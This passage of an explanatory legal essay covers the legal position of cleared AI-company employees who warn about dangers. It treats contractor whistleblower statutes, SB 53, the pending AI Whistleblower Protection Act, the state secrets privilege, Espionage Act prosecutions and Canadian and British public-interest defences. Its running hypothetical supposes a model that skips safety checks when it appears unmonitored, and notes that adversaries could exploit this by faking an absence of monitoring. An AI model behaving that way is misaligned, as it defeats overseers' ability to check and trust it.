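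The signatories could protest openly because their argument didn't depend on secrets. If some of them later received clearances and joined the project, they would learn whether their fears were justified but would not be free to tell the others.

### What a clearance adds to a company job

To do classified work, a company needs a facility clearance, which is the government's finding that it may have access to classified information. Under the federal industrial security rules, 32 CFR part 117, an agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company for one. The government examines whether foreign owners or investors could influence it. The company's senior manager, its security officer and the official who runs its insider-threat program must all hold clearances.

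So at least one senior person at the company can usually hear a classified concern, if that person also has a need to know. But the company's best expert may not be eligible for a clearance. Only US citizens can get one, though in rare cases the government grants a foreigner limited access. The evaluator in the invented example probably couldn't get a second opinion from a Canadian colleague.

Cleared staff must also report parts of their private lives. These include unofficial contacts with anyone they know or suspect works for foreign intelligence, and continuing relationships with foreigners that involve affection or personal obligation. They must report personal trips abroad in advance. These rules are sensible precautions against spies, who have reason to take an interest in AI researchers, but they are easy to break by accident in a field with so many international conferences, research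 groups and friendships.

A company with cleared staff must also tell the government about "adverse information" that casts doubt on whether a cleared employee should keep access, and it must monitor what staff do on its classified systems. The rules forbid reports based on rumor, but a manager who is angry about an employee's complaint can still report a real lapse that he would otherwise have ignored.

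The rules also bar a company from releasing information about a classified contract, even unclassified information, until the government has reviewed it as the contract specifies. OpenAI could therefore need approval before publishing a system card for a version of its model built under such a contract, even if every sentence in the card were unclassified.

### Two promises of secrecy

The evaluator would sign both the government's standard nondisclosure agreement and her company's. Her employer can't release her from the government agreement, which is a promise to the United States. The company agreement protects the company's confidential information, and she generally remains bound by it even if the government approves her manuscript.

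Suppose she wants to write an article about the skipped safety checks. It might describe the company's training method, which may be a trade secret but not classified, and name the agency using the model, which may be classified but have no commercial value. The finding itself could be both classified and a trade secret. She would need the government to clear the article and the company to permit it, and either could refuse for reasons unrelated to the other's.

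Federal law limits a company's power to stop cleared employees from reporting to the government. Federal contracting rules generally bar contractors from using confidentiality agreements to stop employees from lawfully reporting waste, fraud or abuse to investigators authorized to receive it. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also protects people who confidentially give trade secrets to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. Neither provision mentions danger, so an employee who wants to report a danger but has found no wrongdoing must look for protection in the laws on reprisal.

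### What contractor law protects

Congress has written separate protections for defense contractors, most other federal contractors, intelligence contractors and Energy Department contractors. "Danger" in this table means a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

| Law | Is danger enough without lawbreaking? | Protected recipients | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense and NASA contractors (10 U.S.C. 4701) | Yes | Members of Congress, committee staff, inspectors general, GAO, contract overseers, law enforcement, courts, and company officials responsible for addressing misconduct | The agency can order reinstatement and back pay. The employee can sue if it refuses or takes more than 210 days |
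| Most other federal contractors (41 U.S.C. 4712) | Yes | The same kinds of recipients | The same |
| Intelligence contractors (50 U.S.C. 3234, extended to them in 2018) | Yes | They include the director of national intelligence, the contracting agency's head and inspector general, the intelligence community's inspector general, and the congressional intelligence committees | An administrative complaint, with no clear right to sue |
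| Contractors at Energy Department sites (10 CFR part 708) | Yes | Energy Department officials, members of Congress, other officials who oversee the site, and the employer | The department can order reinstatement and back pay |
| Energy Department defense work, classified disclosures (42 U.S.C. 7239) | No | Members and cleared staff of the relevant oversight committees, the department's inspector general, the FBI, and others the energy secretary designates | The secretary can order the contractor to undo the reprisal |

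The law can protect an employee for reporting to someone who is not authorized to receive a particular secret. The defense contractor law forbids a company to fire an employee for taking evidence of danger to a member of Congress, but it gives her no right to include classified information. For a secret finding, a safer choice is the Defense Department's inspector general, which accepts classified complaints over secure networks.

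Neither general contractor law protects employees of an intelligence agency's contractor if their disclosure concerns an intelligence agency's activities, or if they discovered the information while working for one. This exception left a serious gap in protection until 2018, when Congress extended the intelligence agencies' ban on reprisals to contractor employees, including reprisals through their clearances. These employees still have a much weaker remedy than other contractors' employees, because it depends on the executive branch.

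Because of the exception, staff protections can depend on which agency is the customer. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use the company's services. Staff working under the February agreement are therefore probably covered by the defense contractor law and could eventually go to court. If the NSA became a customer, a colleague doing the same tests for it would probably not have that right.

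The Energy Department program deals with classified disclosures most directly. Congress required it in 1999 for federal and contractor staff in the department's defense work. They can give classified information to the listed recipients if they follow the department's security guidance. Roy Woodruff, who worked for the University of California at Livermore, would have been the kind of employee it was meant for. But the law requires direct and specific evidence of lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority or a false statement to Congress. An honest disagreement about the X-ray laser might not have met that standard, and evidence that a model behaves dangerously in a test might not meet it either.

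Public discussion of AI whistleblowing tends to overlook the contractor laws. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) observe in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that protections for private-sector workers generally cover specific kinds of wrongdoing, and that AI warnings fall outside them. That is true of most companies, but the defense contractor law covers warnings of danger and doesn't expressly require the danger to arise from the contract. If no such requirement is implied, an employee of any AI company with a Pentagon contract could already have some protection for a warning about a commercial model.

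The Pentagon's $200 million award to OpenAI in June 2025 was an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible kind of deal that most procurement laws don't cover. The company could plausibly argue that such a deal doesn't make it a contractor under the statute, and an employee deciding whether to risk her job can't be sure that a court would disagree.

### "Right to Warn"

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymously, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that prevented criticism, create anonymous reporting processes, support open criticism, and not retaliate against employees who share confidential information about risks. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, lists these demands in its case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*.

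The letter followed a dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements. Departing staff risked losing equity they had already earned unless they promised never to criticize the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign, although his equity made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. After news coverage in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity and dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard agreements. Kokotajlo was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

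A company that adopted all four of the letter's principles would have to stop punishing staff for revealing its secrets, but the government could still revoke their clearances or prosecute them for revealing classified information.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, protects some employees of companies that develop the most advanced models. It covers staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which would include an evaluator with that job. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

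She could report a violation of the law itself or a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic" risk. Sayidali and colleagues note that the threshold for "catastrophic" is more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A model that skips checks in a test might contribute to such a disaster, but she would need to explain how.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government. If the danger comes from how an agency lawfully uses the model, the California law may not protect a cleared employee who reports it. The law is more likely to protect her if she fears the company's commercial version has the same flaw. In either case, a state law can't authorize her to give classified federal information to California's attorney general.

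### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with support from both parties. It would ban retaliation against AI company staff who report security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, consider the last category the most important because laws often lag behind new technology.

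One example is a company that finds its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks, adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, and releases the model anyway. It is unclear whether the company has broken a law. Under the bill, an employee wouldn't have to settle that question before reporting the danger to the appropriate officials.

The bill would protect reports to government officials and within the company, but not to journalists or watchdog groups. Companies couldn't make staff waive these rights or force their claims into private arbitration, and successful claimants could receive double back pay. Bullock and Arnold think the bill would probably not cover fears of highly speculative future harm. They defend its limits as a way to address the reasonable concern that a disgruntled employee could hand trade secrets to a competitor.

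Grassley's original bill was still pending in early November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September, Grassley tried to speed up the original bill through unanimous consent, a procedure any one senator can block. Commentators disagree about whom the original bill covers. Legal 500 includes independent contractors, while Sayidali and colleagues say the defense amendment added them.

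For a cleared employee, the bill's main benefit would be a clearer right to sue an AI company. It would not authorize the officials who may receive protected reports to see classified information. An employee could tell a labor investigator that the company had punished her for a warning, but might be unable to say what the warning was about.

### *United States v. Reynolds*

Even an employee with a right to sue may lose her case if the government invokes the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of court. The modern rule on the privilege comes from a lawsuit over the deaths of contractor employees.

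On October 6, 1948, an Air Force B-29 bomber caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia, while testing secret electronic equipment. Nine people died, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued the government for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of surviving crew members. The Air Force refused, arguing that releasing the documents would seriously hamper national security, but offered to let the survivors testify about unclassified matters.

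The trial judge ordered the government to show him the documents privately so he could decide whether they contained secrets. When it still refused, he treated the Air Force's negligence as established and awarded the widows $225,000.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), by six votes to three. It held that the head of the department must formally claim the privilege after personally considering the matter. The judge must then decide whether there is a reasonable danger that the evidence would expose military secrets. If the circumstances make that danger clear enough, the judge shouldn't insist on seeing the documents, even privately. The more the other side needs the evidence, the more closely the judge should examine the claim. But no need can overcome the privilege once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake.

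The Court thought the widows could try to prove their case through the survivors, so it accepted the government's claim without reading the report. The widows settled for $170,000.

In 2000 Judith Loether, whose father was one of the engineers killed, found the report through a website that sold declassified accident records. The report described an engine fire, the Air Force's failure to fit heat shields that its own orders required, and the poor emergency briefing given to the civilians. It did not explain how the secret equipment worked. The families went back to court, accusing the government of deceiving the judges.

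A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2005, finding that the Air Force hadn't committed fraud because its claim could be read as covering details of the bomber as well as the equipment. That explanation isn't absurd, since in 1948 the B-29 was still in service and the Soviet Union was building copies of it. But the report plainly contained evidence of negligence that the widows had needed, and a judge could have read it in an afternoon. Nobody outside the government could check the Air Force's claim for about half a century.

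Only the government can invoke the state secrets privilege, but a private company can benefit from it. When the government invokes it in a lawsuit between an employee and a contractor, the judge may exclude the secret evidence and let the case continue. The judge may also dismiss the case if, without that evidence, the employee can't prove her claim or the company can't fairly defend itself. Nira Schwartz's fraud suit against the missile contractor TRW ended after the government invoked the privilege.

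### The evaluator as a company employee

Suppose the evaluator works for an AI company under an ordinary Pentagon contract that doesn't involve intelligence. The defense contractor law may not protect her if she complains to her manager, because it covers reports inside the company only if they go to someone responsible for investigating or addressing misconduct. She should take the finding to a cleared compliance official or to the Defense Department's inspector general, and explain the substantial and specific danger the skipped checks create.

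If the company then takes her off the project as a reprisal, it can't excuse the action by showing that a Pentagon official asked for it, unless the official had the authority to order it and left the company no choice. If the agency revokes her clearance instead, *Egan* makes that decision very hard to challenge, and the company can say that it has no unclassified job for her.

If the company worked for the NSA, she could use the urgent-concern procedure, which is open to intelligence contractors' employees. But if the company fired her, she would have to rely on inspectors general and agency heads for a remedy.

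Under the Pentagon contract, she could sue after 210 days without a decision, long after the training run had started. Some of her evidence would probably be unclassified, such as the date of her complaint, years of good reviews and an email from her manager calling her disloyal. That evidence might show why the company punished her. She would also have to show that she reasonably believed the model was dangerous, and the company could answer that any competent tester would have noticed that the unmonitored tasks were longer. Both sides would then need the test results. If the government successfully claimed the privilege over them, the judge might dismiss the case without deciding whether the company had retaliated.

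## What does the Espionage Act do to people who go public?

The US laws that protect cleared staff against reprisal do not cover employees who give classified information to a journalist. Those employees can also go to prison under the Espionage Act of 1917. The Act makes no exception for disclosures that reveal a danger or benefit the public, and judges have generally stopped defendants from explaining their motives to a jury.

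*Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (Mulligan and Elsea, 2023) describes overlapping laws, none of which makes every unauthorized disclosure a crime. The most important for people who speak to the press is section 793 of the criminal code, part of the Espionage Act. Subsection (d) covers people who hold information lawfully, such as an engineer with reports from her own project. Subsection (e) covers people who hold it without authorization, such as an employee who has taken a report home. Either offense carries up to ten years in prison, and prosecutors often charge several counts. Both subsections can also apply to someone who keeps the material without showing it to anyone.

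### What prosecutors have to prove

To convict someone of telling a secret to a journalist, prosecutors have to prove four elements, which come from the U.S. Code's *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information*:

1. The information relates to the national defense.
2. The defendant had reason to believe that it could be used to injure the United States or to the advantage of any foreign nation.
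3. The defendant communicated it willfully.
4. The recipient was not entitled to receive it.

In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court described "national defense" as a "generic concept of broad connotations" that covers the armed forces and related preparations. Prosecutors must show that disclosure is at least potentially damaging to the United States or useful to a foreign government. The jury decides whether they have shown this, but Mulligan and Elsea note that courts seem to defer to the executive branch's judgment.

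The Espionage Act covers "national defense information," which doesn't have to be classified. In the Daily Kos post *CRS Report on Publishing Classified Info*, a lawyer for the former NSA official Thomas Drake complains that people often confuse the two. The term "national defense information" comes from the Act, while classification comes from executive orders that presidents issued decades later. But courts generally require that the government has kept the information closely held. In 1945 an appeals court threw out the espionage conviction of Heine, who had compiled reports on the American aircraft industry for Germany, because he had used public sources.

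The "reason to believe" element applies to passing on information, for example in conversation, but not to handing over a document. To meet it, prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone used the information or that any harm followed. A potential benefit to a foreign country, even an ally, is enough.

Judges have disagreed about how much this element requires. In *United States v. Rosen*, a 2006 case against two lobbyists who had received secrets without clearances, the trial judge required proof of a bad-faith purpose to harm the United States or help a foreign government. Prosecutors dropped the case in 2009. But in 2012 the judge in the case of John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer, required only reason to believe that the information was potentially damaging. She held that for someone with access to classified information, this could largely be inferred from its classification. Cleared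 staff therefore have much less room than outsiders to dispute this element.

A person can act "willfully" without malice. The Supreme Court has in some contexts described the term as meaning that the person knows their conduct is unlawful. An engineer who knows that disclosing a secret is forbidden and does so anyway out of conscience has acted willfully, but one who mentions it at a conference because she honestly thinks it is unclassified may not have.

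These elements don't include a good motive or a public benefit. Suppose two analysts each tell a reporter that a missile radar fails in fog. One wants the Army to repair it before soldiers die, and the other wants revenge on a boss who didn't promote him. They could be guilty of the same offense, even if Congress paid for the repair a month later.

### Codes and nuclear secrets

Section 798 covers classified information about codes, encryption systems and communications intelligence, which governments gather by intercepting messages. It also carries up to ten years in prison. Under this section, the information must be classified, but prosecutors don't have to show that it relates to the national defense. Mulligan and Elsea read the section as also requiring that the disclosure harm American interests or benefit a foreign government to the detriment of the United States. The wording can also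 be read as applying that condition only to someone who uses the information, not to someone who publishes it.

The Atomic Energy Act has its own penalties for disclosing Restricted Data, its category of nuclear secrets. Someone who intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can receive life in prison. Someone who lacks that intent but has reason to believe the data will be used for either purpose faces up to ten years. Current and former government and contractor staff who knowingly disclose the data to an unauthorized person face a fine of up to $12,500 even if prosecutors can't prove either state of mind. That is a fairly mild penalty for what is otherwise the country's strictest secrecy regime, but prosecutors can still charge the same disclosure under section 793 of the Espionage Act.

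### *United States v. Morison*

Samuel Loring Morison was a civilian analyst for Navy intelligence who also did paid work for Jane's, a British publisher of military references. In 1984 he gave *Jane's Defence Weekly* three Secret satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier under construction. According to *Leaks Are Not Espionage*, an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, he first lied about it and later said he had wanted to expose the Soviet military buildup.

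Morison argued that the Act was meant for spies. The trial judge, Joseph Young, disagreed, saying the danger was "just as great when this information is leaked to the press" (Multinational Monitor's *Corporate Secrecy v. The Right* (1986)). Young also refused to let the jury hear testimony about Morison's patriotism, which he held was irrelevant because acting "willfully" does not require a bad motive (Knight First Amendment Institute's *District Ct. Op., United States v. Morison* (1985)). The jury convicted Morison of espionage and theft of government property, and Young sentenced him to two years in prison.

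In *United States of America v. Samuel Loring Morison* (1988), the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and Virginia, upheld Morison's conviction. The court found that the text of subsections (d) and (e) covers people who give information to the press, and it rejected his First Amendment argument (Knight First Amendment Institute's *Appellate Ct. Op., United States v. Morison* (1988)). The CIA told its staff in an internal memo, *U.S. v. Morison*, that the Act now applied to leakers regardless of motive. President Clinton pardoned Morison in 2001, but the ruling still applies in the region that contains the Pentagon, the CIA and the NSA.

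Judges had excluded motive before. Daniel Ellsberg, who gave newspapers a secret history of the Vietnam War, recalled that the judge at his 1973 trial wouldn't let him answer when his lawyer asked why he had copied the history. At Chelsea Manning's 2013 court-martial, the judge mostly left motive for sentencing.

The argument for excluding evidence of motive is that jurors should decide whether the defendant committed the crime, and sympathy for her reasons might lead them to acquit someone who did. This holds if motive is irrelevant to every element of the crime, but in practice motive can be hard to separate from what a defendant believed. An engineer might, for example, leave a radar's frequencies out of her account because she wants the radar repaired and not exploited. The omission is evidence that she thought an enemy couldn't use what remained, which bears on "reason to believe". It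 also makes her look conscientious, which the jury isn't supposed to consider. The judge has to decide how much of her story to admit.

### How the rules for classified evidence affect a trial

Defendants accused of disclosing classified information may need to use other classified information in their defense. Before 1980, they could threaten to reveal it in open court, and prosecutors sometimes dropped charges to prevent that. Congress responded by passing the Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA).

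Under CIPA, a judge can let prosecutors delete or summarize classified material in the evidence they give the defense. The defendant must tell the government before trial which classified information she expects to reveal. At a closed hearing, the judge decides what is relevant and admissible. The government can offer a substitute, such as an unclassified summary or a statement admitting a fact. The judge must accept a substitute that gives the defendant substantially the same ability to make her case. If the judge rejects the substitute, the attorney general can still forbid disclosure, but the judge can then dismiss some or all of the charges.

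These rules keep the defendant from surprising prosecutors at trial. Her lawyers usually need clearances, and they may have to argue about documents they can't discuss with outside experts. But CIPA can also hurt the prosecution. In 2011, shortly before Drake's trial was due to start, the judge rejected some of the government's proposed substitutes for classified evidence. Prosecutors withdrew evidence they didn't want to expose and ended up dropping the felony charges.

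The widows in *Reynolds* had to proceed without the accident report, but in a criminal trial the government must either disclose secret evidence the defendant needs or drop the charge.

### The main cases

In the last column of this table, "yes" means the person seems to have disclosed the information mainly to inform the public about government conduct, not that the disclosure did more good than harm.

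| Person | Disclosure | Internal channels first? | Charge | Outcome | Public-interest disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Ellsberg | A secret history of the Vietnam War, the Pentagon Papers (1971) | He approached members of Congress, who did not publish it | Espionage Act, theft, conspiracy | A judge dismissed the case in 1973 over government misconduct | Yes |
| Thomas Drake | Waste and mismanagement at the NSA, to a newspaper; he denied disclosing secrets | Yes: superiors, the Pentagon's inspector general and congressional staff | Section 793(e), for keeping documents, and other felonies | Prosecutors dropped the felonies; he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor and got a year's probation | Yes |
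| John Kiriakou | A covert CIA colleague's name, to a journalist | None known | Intelligence Identities Protection Act, Espionage Act | He pleaded guilty to naming the colleague; 30 months | Disputed |
| Chelsea Manning | Hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic records, to WikiLeaks | She said a superior had dismissed a concern about detainees in Iraq | Espionage Act, aiding the enemy and other offenses | Acquitted of aiding the enemy, guilty of most other charges; 35 years, which President Obama cut to about seven | Partly |
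| Edward Snowden | NSA surveillance programs, to journalists (2013) | Disputed: he says he raised concerns, but the NSA says it found no such complaint | Sections 793(d) and 798, theft | No trial; he lives in Russia | Largely |
| Reality Winner | One NSA report on Russian hacking related to the 2016 election | None known | Section 793(e) | She pleaded guilty; 63 months | Yes |
| Daniel Hale | Documents about American drone strikes, to a reporter | None known | Sections 793 and 798, theft | He pleaded guilty to one count; 45 months | Yes |
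| Jack Teixeira | Military intelligence, including on Ukraine, to an online chat group | None | Section 793(e) | He pleaded guilty; 15 years | No |

Kiriakou is marked "Disputed" because he publicly criticized CIA torture. He and his supporters believe the government prosecuted him for that criticism, but he was convicted of naming a colleague, which did little to inform anyone about torture. Manning and Snowden both exposed matters of public importance. They also released records with no obvious connection to wrongdoing, and Manning could not have read everything she sent.

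Mulligan and Elsea found that no court had ever acquitted anyone on the ground that the public interest in a leak justified it. That is partly because so few defendants reach a verdict. Of the eight people in the table, only Manning did, and she had chosen trial by a judge alone. A defendant who admits the disclosure but can't tell jurors her reasons has little to say in her defense, so a guilty plea for a shorter sentence looks better. The exclusion of motive therefore affects even cases in which no judge has to rule on it.

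Motive can still count at sentencing. Teixeira, who shared secrets with online friends, received the longest sentence of those in the table who pleaded guilty. But he also exposed far more material than Winner, so the comparison can't show how much a good motive reduces a sentence.

Drake is the only person in the table who had clearly tried several official channels first. He could claim more credibly than most that he had done what the government asks of a worried employee, yet he lost his career and spent more than a year under felony indictment. Looking only at the outcome, one could argue equally well that the system is fair, since a judge made prosecutors choose between keeping information secret and keeping their charges, and the prosecutors lost.

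### Prosecutions and searches in 2025 and 2026

The FBI searched the home and office of John Bolton, the former national security advisor, in August 2025. That October a grand jury indicted him on 18 counts of transmitting or keeping national defense information. The indictment accused him of sending diary-like notes to relatives, and he pleaded not guilty.

In January 2026, the FBI searched the home of a Washington Post reporter, Hannah Natanson, while investigating a contractor accused of taking classified material. The search alarmed press groups because the government had traditionally pursued sources rather than reporters. As of 2023, it had never prosecuted a traditional news organization for publishing leaked information, according to Mulligan and Elsea.

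In April prosecutors in North Carolina charged Courtney Williams, an Army veteran, with leaking classified material to a journalist. In October the Justice Department brought a separate case against Ian Brinksman, a former CIA contractor, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026). The FBI alleges that he opened five classified reports outside his duties and passed their contents to Aída Chávez, a journalist he was dating, who published matching articles in her newsletter.

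The case against Brinksman is largely circumstantial. The FBI says that no more than six people at the government facility visited the newsletter's page, and that it identified only Brinksman as having viewed all five articles and opened all five reports. Chávez had written that she believed the public deserved to know about the CIA assessments (The Straits Times' *US accuses government contractor of leaking classified info to girlfriend’s Substack* (2026)). Even if Brinksman agreed with her, that belief wouldn't be a defense. The charges were unproven when the government announced them. JNS's *CIA contractor charged with leaking secrets about Israel to journalist girlfriend* reported that prosecutors had not charged Chávez.

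In the most contested case, prosecutors charged James Comey, the former FBI director, with two Espionage Act counts on October 5, 2026, over a disclosure to The New York Times exactly ten years earlier. His lawyers say that someone else spoke to the reporter and that two earlier investigations ended without charges, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Former FBI director charged with leaking defense information* (2026).

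The immediate dispute is whether prosecutors met a deadline. A note in the U.S. Code's *Espionage and Censorship* chapter allows ten years for an "indictment" under section 793. Prosecutors filed an "information", a charge that no grand jury has approved. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, argues that this doesn't meet the deadline. He seems right about the wording, since Congress expressly allows either kind of charge to meet the ordinary five-year limit but mentions only an indictment in the ten-year note. The judge had not yet ruled in early November, according to *'Obviously a sham'* (Burris, 2026).

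These cases are not a complete list, and they have little in common with a safety warning. But they suggest the Justice Department was willing to bring leak charges aggressively in late 2026, including against a prominent critic of the president. An employee considering disclosure can't assume that prosecutors will overlook a minor or old case.

### Who gets to decide what is secret?

After Brinksman's arrest, Attorney General Todd Blanche said the contractor had "exempted himself from a federal law" protecting classified information (Townhall's *FBI Arrests Government Contractor Over Alleged Leaks of Classified Defense Information* (2026)). The government has long argued that no individual may declassify information at will. Voters choose the president and Congress, who decide what to keep secret. If anyone with a clearance could overrule them, the least cautious of millions of people would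 set the country's secrecy policy. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson made a similar point in a separate opinion in *Morison*, writing that a leaker's motives mattered less than who should have the final say.

Another reason for the rule is that people who disclose a secret may not know what harm the disclosure could do. An engineer might expose a radar's blind spot to get it repaired, without knowing that a rescue mission next week depends on the enemy not finding out. She could be responsible for deaths even if she was sincere and right about the flaw.

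Critics reply that the Act treats leaking to the public too much like spying, which they consider morally different. The Los Angeles Times opinion article objected that prosecutors needn't prove any harm to national security. The American Civil Liberties Union warned that convicting Morison could give the government a working version of Britain's Official Secrets Act, according to The Washington Post's *Morison Convicted of Spying, Stealing Navy Documents* (1985). Critics also point to selective enforcement, since senior officials often leak to the press without punishment. David Petraeus, a former CIA director, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor and received probation after giving his biographer notebooks of classified information.

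The government has a strong argument that an employee shouldn't have the final word on disclosure. But letting a jury hear her reasons wouldn't give her the final word, because the jury could still convict her. The argument from democratic accountability is weakest when officials use secrecy to hide a problem from Congress, because the voters' representatives then haven't decided anything. But if prosecutors had to prove harm, as critics prefer, the government would often have to confirm the secret and explain its value in order to punish the person who revealed it.

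### If the evaluator spoke to a journalist

Suppose the evaluator told a reporter that the model on her classified project skips its safety checks when it seems to detect no monitoring. She learned this lawfully through her job, so subsection (d) would apply. The reporter is not entitled to receive the finding. A person with her training would almost certainly know that it was classified, and if she did, prosecutors could probably prove that she spoke willfully.

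No published ruling appears to have settled whether a finding about an AI model's behavior relates to the national defense. The answer could depend on what the model does. Prosecutors could easily argue that the finding qualifies if the model selected missile targets, but would have a harder time if it sorted travel claims. They could argue that an adversary who knew of the flaw would try to make the model skip its checks during an attack by giving it signs that nobody was monitoring it.

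Her lawyers could answer that researchers have published similar findings about commercial models, so an adversary would learn little. Heine's case gives that argument some support, but only for information that is already public, and nobody outside the project knew that *this* model behaved that way. Her defense might be stronger if she had said only that some AI models behave differently under observation, though a court could still find that, because of her job, the remark confirmed how this model behaved.

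It is also unclear how the Act would apply if her manager were right and the model only made more mistakes on long tasks. Her claim about its behavior would then be false, and a false claim may not be national defense information. But her statement might still reveal true facts, such as what the project was testing.

"Reason to believe" would probably be the hardest element for her to contest. Even if she sincerely thought that publicity would make the country safer by forcing the project to rerun her tests, she could still have reason to believe that a foreign government could use what she said, which is all the statute requires. Prosecutors would point to the classification as evidence. If she had given the reporter a test transcript, they wouldn't have to prove this element.

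Section 798 would matter only if her account revealed something about codes or intercepted communications, as it might if the model analyzed them for the NSA. The Atomic Energy Act would matter if she repeated a model's answer about nuclear weapon design.

At trial, she might not be able to tell the jury that the training run was two weeks away, or that her manager had refused her the computing time, if the judge thought these facts were relevant only to her motive. She could still dispute whether the finding related to the national defense. To do that, she would want to show jurors the test results, and the judge would have to decide under CIPA whether a summary could replace them. A summary such as "the model sometimes omitted a procedure" might protect the secret but leave jurors unable to judge whether an enemy could exploit the flaw.

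The case would be considerably weaker if she had found the same flaw only in the company's commercial model, during ordinary company testing. The finding would then belong to the company, and the government would not have classified it. A prosecutor could still claim that the Espionage Act covered a flaw in software the military also used, because the Act doesn't depend on classification. But courts have looked for secrets that the government itself closely holds, and a finding the government never had probably wouldn't qualify.

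## Would a public-interest defense change that?

If American prosecutors charged the evaluator, her lawyers could dispute whether her finding related to the national defense, but probably not whether disclosing it did any good. A public-interest defense would let them argue that it did more good than harm. Canada has such a defense, Britain considered one and shelved it, and Congress has enacted none of the versions its members have proposed. The Canadian, British and American versions differ a lot, and Canada's probably wouldn't help her.

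### What the accused could argue

Suppose a naval engineer tells a newspaper that a submarine's escape hatch jams in cold water, after her superiors ignored two memos about it. Under a public-interest defense, she could admit that she told the newspaper, show the jury the memos and call a sailor who got stuck during a drill. Prosecutors could reply that her account also revealed how deep the submarine dives.

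Lawmakers have to decide who bears the burden of proof. When the evidence is evenly balanced, the engineer loses if she must prove that her disclosure served the public, but wins if she only has to raise the argument and prosecutors must disprove it. The difference is large in secrecy cases because the government holds most of the evidence about harm.

They also have to decide whether she must first try internal channels. That requirement gives an agency a chance to fix the hatch quietly, but it can leave an employee without a defense if her agency doesn't answer. Finally, the defense could clear her or only reduce her sentence. American judges can already consider motive at sentencing, so a defense that only reduced her sentence would add little.

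### Canada's defense for exposing crimes

Canada's *Foreign Interference and Security of Information Act* covers people "permanently bound to secrecy", who include current and former staff of listed security agencies and anyone a senior official designates. They face up to 14 years in prison for disclosing "special operational information", such as military plans, secret sources, or the limits of the means used to gather and analyze intelligence. A defendant who proves they acted in the public interest is not guilty.

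The judge or court must first find that the defendant acted to expose a crime. The defendant must have reasonably believed that someone working for the Canadian government had broken a federal criminal law, was doing so or was about to. Only then does the court weigh the public interest in disclosure against the public interest in secrecy, using seven factors:

1. Whether the defendant disclosed no more than was reasonably necessary.
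2. How serious the alleged crime was.
3. Whether the defendant tried other reasonably accessible options and followed the relevant rules.
4. Whether the defendant had reasonable grounds to think disclosure would serve the public interest.
5. What public interest the disclosure was meant to serve.
6. How much harm or risk it created.
7. Whether urgent circumstances justified it.

Before disclosing anything, the defendant must also have taken the concern, with all the relevant information, to the head of the department or, if that wasn't practical, to the deputy attorney general. If no reply came within a reasonable time, the defendant must then have taken it to the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, an independent body. The law waives these steps only if the disclosure was necessary to avoid death or grievous bodily harm.

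The defense first requires that a leaker meant to expose a crime by someone working for Canada, but people can easily mistake it for a broader protection. In a parliamentary hearing transcribed by openparliament.ca, a member quoted the defense's opening line to an official who had criticized leaks about Chinese interference in Canadian elections, and asked whether the public had no interest in knowing. A leaker who wanted only to expose Beijing's interference wouldn't meet the first requirement, because that interference isn't a crime by someone working for Canada.

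### Britain after Shayler

David Shayler worked for MI5, Britain's domestic security service, from 1991 to 1996. He then gave documents to *The Mail on Sunday*, which later returned 29 of them to the government. He said he had exposed illegality and incompetence that put lives at risk. Prosecutors alleged that the newspaper had paid him a substantial sum. They charged him under the Official Secrets Act 1989, which makes it a crime for security staff to disclose intelligence information without authority.

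In *R v David Michael Shayler* (2002), Shayler claimed a public-interest defense. The trial judge had ruled that the Act allowed none, even for a disclosure needed to prevent injury or death. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, agreed that the Act contained no public-interest defense. According to 5RB's *R v Shayler*, the Lords also held that this did not violate the right to free expression in Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, because the ban on disclosure was not absolute. Shayler could have taken his concerns to certain officials or asked permission to publish, and he could have gone to court if they refused.

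The ruling left the jury with little to decide. After the trial, Press Gazette complained in *Drop shield of secrecy* (2002) that jurors couldn't consider whether he had been right to speak. They convicted him, and he received six months in prison.

The Lords' reasoning depends on how well the official routes work. In *Official Secrecy and the Criminalisation of Unauthorised Disclosures*, the legal scholar Oliver Butler doubts that a court today would always find it enough that an employee who is refused permission to disclose can challenge the refusal before a judge. An employee with two weeks to stop something would usually run out of time if they had to ask permission and then challenge the refusal in court.

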